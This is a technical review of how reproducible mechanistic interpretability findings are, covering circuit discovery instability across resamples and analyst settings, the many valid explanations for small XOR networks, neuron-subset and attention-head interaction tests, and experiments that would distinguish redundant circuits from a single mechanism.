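Truong (2026) points out in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that the susceptibility framework does not test whether a response is reproducible when training continues. Susceptibilities are calculated from a distribution over weights, so repeating the calculation tests only the sampler. A biologist, by contrast, can perturb a cell twice and compare the two responses.

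Truong measured reproducibility for a different perturbation, tripling the weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) for 200 steps. The models were one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 97). From each of 114 saved points in 20 training runs, Truong continued training three times with the perturbation and three times without it. Each perturbed run had an unperturbed counterpart with the same sequence of training examples, so the two differed only in the perturbation.

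The response was the difference in the logarithm of the test loss between the two partners. Truong compared how much this varied between saved points with how much it varied between repeats from the same point:

ρ = (variance between points)/(variance between points + variance between repeats).

A value of 1 means that repeats agree perfectly. After 500 steps, the two variances were 0.133 and 0.009, so ρ was 0.93. It fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000. The differences between saved points grew, but the random differences between repeats grew much faster.

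A response can therefore be stable over a short period in a partly trained network and become much harder to measure later. Truong changed the training procedure instead of the data and measured the whole network instead of individual heads, so this does not test susceptibilities directly. A direct test would continue training on slightly reweighted text, repeat this with different random batches, and check whether each head's loss changes as its susceptibility predicts. The retraining experiments with induction heads come closest, but they made large changes to the data from the start of training.

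Truong also tried to predict the responses from 15 measurements of each network's weights, activity and gradients. Within a training run, these measurements contained information about the response that the loss and the size of the weights did not. When Truong used them to find networks in different runs that would respond alike, the matches improved by 16.1%. But shuffling the additional information between runs gave an equal or greater improvement in 30% of cases, so the gain may not have been real. Measurements that locate a network within its own training run may not be comparable between runs. The induction circuit appeared in four separately trained models, which is some evidence that comparisons between runs can work, at least for a large and well-known structure.

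### The limits of sampling and its cost

Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality the method's main limitation. Successive SGLD draws are similar, so 400 draws contain less information than 400 independent ones, and averaging over several chains only partly solves this. Researchers still have a poor understanding of how the step size and other settings affect the estimates. In the bracket experiments, Wang and Murfet found that larger steps could make the sampler unstable, so they used much smaller ones and 5,000 draws per chain.

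The cost grows with the number of components because each head needs its own sampling run. If C is the number of draws, m the number of heads, T the cost of a training step, k the number of datasets and F the cost of running the model on one of them, the total is roughly

mC(T + kF).

Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 analysing a single saved version of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and about $5,000 on one with 1.4 billion. Both models have 384 heads. Wang and Murfet estimate that one of their token maps for the three-million-parameter transformer takes about three times as much computation as training the model. Scoring enough tokens for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much.

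The measurements should take less compute relative to training as models get larger. For a fixed number of components, the compute for the measurements grows in proportion to model size, while the compute for training grows roughly with the square of model size. Wang and Murfet also suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, so that they would need to sample only some of the tokens. Baker and colleagues see no computational barrier to analysing models with 10 billion parameters, but they do not expect principal component analysis alone to find the interesting structure in models that have learned more complex patterns.

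## Running circuit discovery a hundred times

Researchers traced the name circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, one class of heads at a time. Automated circuit discovery instead uses a program that scores every connection in the model and keeps the strongest ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran such a program on 100 slightly different versions of the same dataset and found that it often produced different circuits.

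### A gradient in place of thousands of interventions

The programs work with edges, each of which carries the output of one component into an input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Measuring every edge's effect exactly, by patching in its value from a second text, takes more than 32,000 runs for each pair of texts.

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the step that calculates derivatives. Let L be the measure of interest, such as the difference between two logits. If an edge carries the list of numbers e on the original text and e′ on the second text, then

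change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the products. One backward pass is enough because the edges entering the same input are added together, so they share a derivative. The program averages the scores over many pairs of texts, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k.

The formula approximates L by its tangent line, so it is exact only if L is linear between the two values. For a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between the estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the exact effects. A later variant, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over several points between the two texts. Méloux and colleagues used it for most of their experiments.

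### The same examples, drawn again

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the latter trained to follow instructions. The tasks were naming the right person, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. They made new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws examples at random from the original dataset and allows repeats. They also tried reworded prompts and fresh examples from the same kind of source.

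They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The last column below gives the circuit error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, fresh examples | Overlap, reworded | Circuit error, resampled |
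|---|---|---|---|---|
| later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| later year, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
| names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| names, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| names, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| verbs, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested | 80% |
| verbs, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested | 75% |
| verbs, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested | 8% |
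| average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 44% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The average includes the verb circuit in GPT-2, which has a single edge and never changes. Without it, the average falls to 0.50.

Several of the Llama circuits also disagree with the full model on most prompts. Because these circuits do not do the task themselves, their instability is weak evidence of how the model does it. The name circuit in GPT-2 is a fairer test because it reproduces the model's answer 89% of the time. Its overlap is 0.67.

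Fresh examples give more stable circuits than resampled ones, which is odd because two fresh datasets should differ from each other by about as much as two bootstrap resamples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives a change of prompts better than individual edges survive sampling noise, but sampling noise alone can't explain the gap. Something else probably differed between the experiments, such as the number of examples or the size of the circuits. The circuit errors also suggest this, since the error for the name task in Llama was 66% with resampled examples and 15% with fresh ones.

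### How a cutoff magnifies small changes

For two of the tasks in GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues also measured every edge's exact effect for each prompt. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. The scores from edge attribution patching varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5%. This can still be enough to change the circuit, because the program must decide whether each edge is in or out. Suppose that it keeps the four strongest of six edges (the scores are invented):

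| Edge | True average | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| F | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

No score differs by more than 9% between the datasets, yet the first gives the circuit A, B, C, D and the second gives A, B, E, F. The circuits share two of six edges, an overlap of 0.33. More prompts would eventually separate the four weaker edges, but only if their true averages differ. Here the cutoff magnifies errors, whereas the biological calculations in *How measurement noise distorts an inferred pathway* magnified them by dividing by a number close to zero.

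A program may also keep different edges depending on whether it ranks them by mean or median effect. An edge that changes the answer by 1 unit on 40% of prompts and doesn't change it on the rest has a mean effect of 0.4 and a median effect of zero. The program may keep this edge if it ranks by the mean, but will drop it if it ranks by the median.

Stability also depends on the size of the perturbation. Méloux and colleagues created the second input by adding random noise to GPT-2's token encodings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. This may be because intermediate noise disrupts only some prompts, whereas weak noise leaves the model close to its normal state and strong noise disrupts almost every prompt. Different strengths also test different things, just as 25% and 80% knockdowns of a protein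 do, so some of the change in the circuit may be correct rather than a sign of instability.

### Prompts that use different circuits

The scores vary both because prompts differ and because the estimates contain errors. Méloux and colleagues attribute the shortcut's larger relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) to estimation noise. However, the shortcut's scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. Their relative spread was larger because their means were proportionally even smaller, so it doesn't measure the estimation error. Comparing estimated and exact effects on the same prompts would measure that error.

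Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separated the two sources more directly in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. To reduce the estimation error, they replaced EAP-IG's score, which multiplies the average derivative by the edge's total change. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the derivative at each step between the two texts by the change during that step, then sums the results. Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays at 1, while the derivative is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG scores the edge 1 × 1 = 1, but CEAP scores it 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, which is what the edge contributed along the path.

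CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's across four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from a pool of about 10,000. Some of the instability therefore comes from the shortcut and can be reduced.

Better scoring did not remove the differences between prompt templates. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb prompts in GPT-2, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. This variation appears to be real, meaning that the model does what a person would call one task in at least two ways.

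That result may be compatible with the overlap of about 0.80 for reworded prompts, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the average circuit can be stable even though no single prompt uses all of it.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

The third source of variation is the analyst's choice of settings. On the later-year task in Llama-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits found with different settings on the same data. One setting ranked edges by their median score and replaced their values with those from a second text. Another used the mean score and replaced values with averages. The two resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.086, although both had an error of about 20%. On the name task, two ways of averaging the derivative gave circuits with an overlap of 0.071.

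The Jaccard index makes some of these disagreements look worse than they are. The two later-year circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so their overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if one had contained the other. In the ordinary Llama model, a 7-edge name circuit and a 448-edge one had an overlap of 0.016, which is 7/448, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested analysts' choices on a much larger scale, using the name task in GPT-2 small. The study asks whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of a model under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before running the main experiment. The options covered:

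- what the discovery program optimises
- how to ablate an edge
- which second text to use
- how to measure a circuit's performance
- how good a circuit must be
- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

One optimisation target crashed in the software library, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard and 8,279 did not.

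The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers matter most and whether the circuit is concentrated or spread out. The claims differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim, which applied to 41.1% of the circuits, was that the circuit is widely spread and mainly in early layers. The next most common, which applied to 28.5%, was that the circuit is small and mainly in late layers.

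Most of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000. Mahale's counts imply that 47% of the pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained, and that about 87% of the circuits behind the early-layer claim have at least 5,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, the claims differed for 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information about where the model does the task, but an analyst could still reach a different conclusion about the layers in more than a quarter of cases.

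Holding the performance measure constant reduced the disagreement more than holding any other single setting constant, but alone it only lowered it from 73.2% to 59.4%. Using the same random sample of prompts lowered it only to 73.1%. In this experiment, the analyst's choices mattered far more than the sampling noise that Méloux and colleagues measured by resampling.

### A shared core with changing edges

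Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task in which the model copies a token from an earlier sequence. They used five Pythia models and five sets of prompts, four of which contained words of a particular frequency. For each set, they ran discovery three times on new samples. They used ACDC, a program that removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. It measures these changes with actual interventions instead of gradients.

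In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs on the same kind of prompt. Yet across all the models, a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another run was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on prompts from its own run.

In the largest model, a strict core of only the edges found for all five sets of prompts kept just 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found for at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. A working core therefore includes some edges that discovery sometimes leaves out, presumably because other edges can take their place, as backup heads do.

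In the largest model, the strict core also included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads, a familiar mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, the same tests detected the difference, so the method can recognise separate mechanisms when they exist.

Some evidence from Méloux and colleagues is also consistent with a core of edges that recur across circuits. They collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2, varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

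Mahale disputes that the circuits are interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is a weak test of whether circuits share a mechanism. The least accurate circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to guessing between two names, and the most accurate made so few errors that small disturbances could decide which prompts they got wrong. A better test would compare only accurate circuits and swap their internal activity, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for different sets of prompts.

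The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept one program and one set of options for each model, so their core shows stability across data but not across the choices different analysts might make. When they tried EAP-IG on the four larger models, its circuits reached only 2% to 15% accuracy, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore be specific to gradient methods.

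Whether the changing edges matter depends on what the circuit is used for. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to find directions in a model's activity that reduce unwanted behaviour. On two tasks, circuits from two samples of examples had overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77, but the resulting directions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. The method averages over many features, so swapping a few edges has little effect on the direction. This averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know which head feeds which, because that depends on the individual edges.

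### Thresholds, votes and distributions

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap resamples and reporting the overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is at least 0.8. In their resampling results, only the one-edge circuit passes. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model would fail, with an average overlap of 0.39 between runs, although they transfer almost perfectly. A bad circuit can pass if it is large enough, since two random selections of 90% of a model's edges overlap by about 0.82. The overlap is easier to interpret when a report also gives the circuit's size, the overlap expected by chance, and each circuit's accuracy on the other resamples.

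Resampling cannot reveal an error that recurs in every dataset. A gradient approximation to patching can produce the same wrong edge a hundred times, just as two small interfering RNAs against ERK can give the same false link. Checking a sample of the chosen and rejected edges with exact patching would help catch such errors. Measuring the effect of analysts' choices requires a separate test that varies the settings while keeping the data and circuit size fixed.

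Resampling can also be part of the discovery method. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run discovery on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that nearly all the runs select. If each subset drops an example with probability p, and a component must appear in more than a share τ of the runs, its place in the circuit is guaranteed against

log(1.5 − τ)/log p

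changes to the dataset, rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, their default for image models, the result is one added, removed or replaced example. Larger datasets allow stronger guarantees.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the voted circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than those from EAP-IG at the same accuracy. This suggests that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary. But the guarantee from Anani and colleagues covers changes to the examples, not to the settings. Voting can also discard edges that the circuit needs. If either of two edges can perform the same function and each run selects only one, both may fall below the threshold.

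Méloux and colleagues also propose reporting a distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit, using the bootstrap results as a first approximation. The distribution would include both of those edges and show how often each appears, much as the Bayesian version of modular response analysis gives a probability for each link. But a bootstrap distribution reflects only sampling noise, and several explanations may fit even perfect measurements (*Counting all the explanations that fit*).

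A list of how often each edge appears would also omit which edges appear together. Suppose that edges P and Q each appear in half of the circuits. They may be substitutes that never appear together, or two steps of one route that always do. The list would show 50% for each edge in both cases. Researchers should therefore publish the full set of circuits, so that others can check which edges replace one another and which occur together.

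## Counting all the explanations that fit

Testing more prompts can show which of two edges has the larger effect, but it can't distinguish between two circuits that both reproduce the behaviour exactly. For linear gene networks, theorems state which perturbations leave only one possible explanation. For neural networks, researchers have mostly counted the explanations that fit. Before their work on resampling, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer could test every possible circuit (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

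### Eighty-five circuits for one logic function

One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors.

They then searched for readings of each circuit. A reading labels every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and is valid if the labels in one layer always give the right labels in the next. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, about 45,500 in total.

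An invented network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have two readings. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = max(0, 3(a + b) − 1), output = 5h₁ − 2h₂.

| True inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Labelling h₁ as a gate requires choosing a cutoff above which it counts as true. A cutoff of 0.5 makes it an OR gate, and a cutoff of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The same is true of h₂. Since XOR means "OR but not AND", the output is correct whether h₁ is the OR gate and h₂ the AND gate or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one of their circuits, which contain the same ambiguity. In half of them, one first-layer neuron is labelled NAND (not AND) and its neighbour NOR (not OR), and in the other half the labels are swapped.

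Swapping values can show whether h₂ is the AND gate or the OR gate in the invented network. When only one input is true, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 2. Replacing h₂ with 5, its value when both inputs are true, lowers the output from 1 to −5, which counts as false. The output should become false if h₂ is the AND gate, because the swap turns AND on. If h₂ were the OR gate, it would be true both before and after the swap, so the output should not change.

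Méloux and colleagues also used swaps like this one. They started from a formula for XOR and searched for neurons where swapping values had exactly the effect the formula predicts. They tried only two formulas on the first network and found that 159 ways of matching them to neurons passed every swap, including at least one for each formula.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches that passed the swaps rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. These figures are underestimates because the search left out the largest circuits. Training a network on more logic functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network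 trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 error-free circuits.

These numbers are much larger than the number of different mechanisms. Adding a connection with no effect to an error-free circuit gives another error-free circuit, so ten such connections can turn one circuit into 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Some readings also differ only in wording. In another XOR network, four formulas passed the swap test, but two of them, "OR and not AND" and "neither AND nor NOR", are the same rule. The location of the OR gate in that network was still ambiguous, because either of two neurons could fill that role.

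### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that many explanations fit. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may need only one that works. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

For people who want a single explanation, the researchers suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test at once. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different account of how a network works. The researchers accept that a unique explanation may be impossible to reach.

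The practical view is reasonable, but it depends on which predictions someone needs. Both readings of the invented network predict its output for every normal input, but only one predicts the effect of changing h₂. Anyone who plans to edit a model needs an explanation that has correctly predicted the effects of similar edits.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, but a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets. Yavuz measured every subset of selected groups in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. These groups include the capital-city neurons described earlier. Zeroing those neurons cut the margin (the right option's logit minus the wrong option's) by 27%, but swapping had almost no effect.

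These neurons typically had a value of about 2.53 and varied by only 0.12 between questions, so a swap changes a neuron by about 5% as much as zeroing does. If the effect on the margin is proportional to the change in the neurons, swapping all 12 should change the margin by about 1%, close to what Yavuz measured.

The group had passed several other checks, none of which revealed that the signal was nearly constant. Zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect, while zeroing the selected ones also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. The effect of each subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects. The result of zeroing is what an engineer needs when deciding which neurons to delete, but finding where the model stores a fact requires the result of swapping.

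Yavuz's other task used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they take when the model answers only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

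| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| flipped questions with two separate subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| pairs of neurons that interact | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

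Two separate subsets that each flip the answer do not have to be backups for each other. Suppose that the margin is 2 and that changing any one of six neurons lowers it by 0.8. Changing any three lowers it by 2.4, which flips the answer, so the six neurons can be split into two subsets that each flip it. If the margin were 4, flipping the answer would take all six. The number of separate subsets can therefore depend on how confident the model was, even if the neurons work in the same way. The results fit this explanation, since separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data.

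Backups would show the opposite pattern. Disrupting either subset would leave the answer unchanged, and only disrupting both would flip it.

The low number of interacting pairs is also weak evidence against backups. Yavuz mostly chose neurons with strong individual effects, so the groups probably left out neurons that matter only when others are missing. An interaction counted only if it was at least 5% of the whole group's effect and at least three times the numerical noise. Smaller interactions may be common, because subsets typically had about 20% less effect than the sum of their neurons' separate effects.

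Some of the shift also did not depend on the intermediate answer. Giving the neurons values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token and did not have the model write out its answer for the separate subsets.

### Pairs of attention heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. Testing every pair is a small experiment compared with the yeast map, which has 23 million double mutants. Testing pairs of edges would take far more computation, because the model's 32,491 edges make about 528 million pairs.

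Most published tests cover pairs within a small set of heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), tested pairs of heads associated with one form of that behaviour.

Besides removing components, a researcher can start from a run in which both are missing and restore one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the two approaches for a part of the model that needs both of its inputs (AND) and a part that needs only one (OR). The table adds a part that sums its inputs, with an output of 1 when both are present.

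| | Output with A removed | Output with both removed | Output with only A restored | Joint loss minus the two separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| either A or B enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A and B add up | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When A and B are backups for each other, restoring A alone reveals its role, but removing A alone does not. When both are needed, the reverse is true. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, acknowledges that none of the three methods it studied finds both inputs of an OR gate.

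*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by running circuit discovery twice, once removing edges and once restoring them. An edge that appears only in the removal run belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the restoration run belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both adds to the output independently. This avoids testing every pair, but the two runs must use equally strict thresholds, or some independent edges will be misclassified as parts of a gate.

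How two heads interact can also change when other heads are ablated. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from GPT-2's name circuit and measured all 1,024 combinations of present and ablated heads. This gave 256 measurements for each of the 45 pairs, one for each combination of the other eight heads. For each pair, they recorded the largest synergy, where the two heads contribute more together than separately, and the largest redundancy, where the heads contribute less together.

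The duplicate-token head and the induction head showed a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, which makes sense because both help find the repeated name. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads, which use that information, had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. Pairs of name movers had substantial synergy and redundancy, averaging 0.272 and 0.165 respectively. Two name movers can therefore work together or substitute for each other, which a single score for the pair would hide. The largest of 256 noisy measurements tends to be too high, so the values are less reliable than the differences between kinds of pair.

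As with three-gene backups in yeast, even a complete table of pairs can miss a larger group. Aghilar and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If the inputs are random, knowing one or two of them does not help predict the output, so every pair has zero interaction when the third input is unknown, even though all three inputs are essential. Testing every set of three heads in GPT-2 small would take 487,344 experiments, which is still possible for a model of this size.

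Experiments on larger groups have found overlapping effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better several models predict a sequence the second time it appears. In each model, it separately removed the five heads with the strongest induction pattern, the rest of a larger group containing them, and the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered by themselves, the reductions in this improvement from removing the two parts added up to well over the reduction from removing the whole group. This resembles the yeast example of two steps in one pathway more than it resembles two backups.

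### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched directly for different circuits that do the same task. After finding one circuit, their program looks for another and penalises any edge it has already used. For the name task in GPT-2, it found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that each gave the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

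The researchers conclude that the model has many separate mechanisms for the task, all active during normal use. Some of their other results suggest more shared structure than the overlap does. Across 20 runs, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them, but those 11 alone were enough to get the right name more than 90% of the time. Each circuit also had hundreds of edges that varied between runs.

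They reduced this shared part to three edges, which scored 86.7%. The edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in a late layer, then to the output. When they banned all three edges, the program could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole task, though it could still find one for each of the two possible name orders.

Removing these edges from the otherwise complete model gave a striking result:

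| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

Testing edges one at a time would have suggested that none of the three matters. The result is also hard to explain as a break in a simple chain, because cutting one link should stop the signal as completely as cutting two. The damage must involve other connections of the same components. The late head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally lower a name's score. A circuit that gives the right answer when everything else is set to zero may therefore work differently from the intact model.

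The two large circuits may not be independent. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46% and the model could no longer do the task, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's edges remained. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 shared edges, or perhaps the thousands of other remaining edges interfered. Removing only the 1,062 edges unique to the first circuit would help to decide, because it would leave the second circuit complete.

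### Redundancy or one mechanism drawn twice

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges that varied across their 75 Pythia circuits had different functions. They added edges that circuit discovery had selected only for words of one frequency to the edges shared by all frequencies. The resulting accuracy gain on words of other frequencies was 81% to 97% of the gain on words of the original frequency.

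They also swapped internal activity between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, and using words of similar frequency in the two prompts made almost no difference. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed its answer, so they are weaker evidence about earlier steps.

By contrast, in the small transformers trained to use two different rules, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The Pythia results therefore favour a single computation that circuit discovery can represent in several ways. They do not rule out redundancy, because a model could use two parallel routes on every prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several circuits would provide evidence specific to redundancy.

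Such an experiment could take two circuits, A and B, that each do the task, and divide their edges into those found only in A, those found only in B, and those found in both:

| What the model contains | Remove edges only in A | Remove edges only in B | Remove both of these sets | Remove the shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two routes that back each other up | small loss | small loss | large loss | large loss only if both routes need them |
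| one mechanism with unimportant extra edges | small loss | small loss | small loss | large loss |

The third removal distinguishes the two cases. The researcher should compare it with removing the same number of other edges from the same layers, because removing a thousand edges of any kind may do damage. Repeating the removal with values from other prompts instead of zeros would show whether the loss comes from missing information or only from the absence of a constant signal, as it did for the capital-city neurons. Restoring each set separately would then test whether either route is enough on its own. To find out whether both routes are active in the intact model, the researcher can use path patching to measure how much each contributes to the answer.

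If none of these experiments has been done, the existing evidence may be too weak to choose between the explanations. The most useful next experiment is then one where the candidate explanations predict different results, such as swapping h₂ in the invented network. If the predictions agree for every feasible intervention, as they do for "OR and not AND" and "neither AND nor NOR", the explanations are two descriptions of one mechanism. If the predictions differ but the measured effect changes from one sample of prompts to the next, the researcher needs more prompts before trying another kind of intervention.
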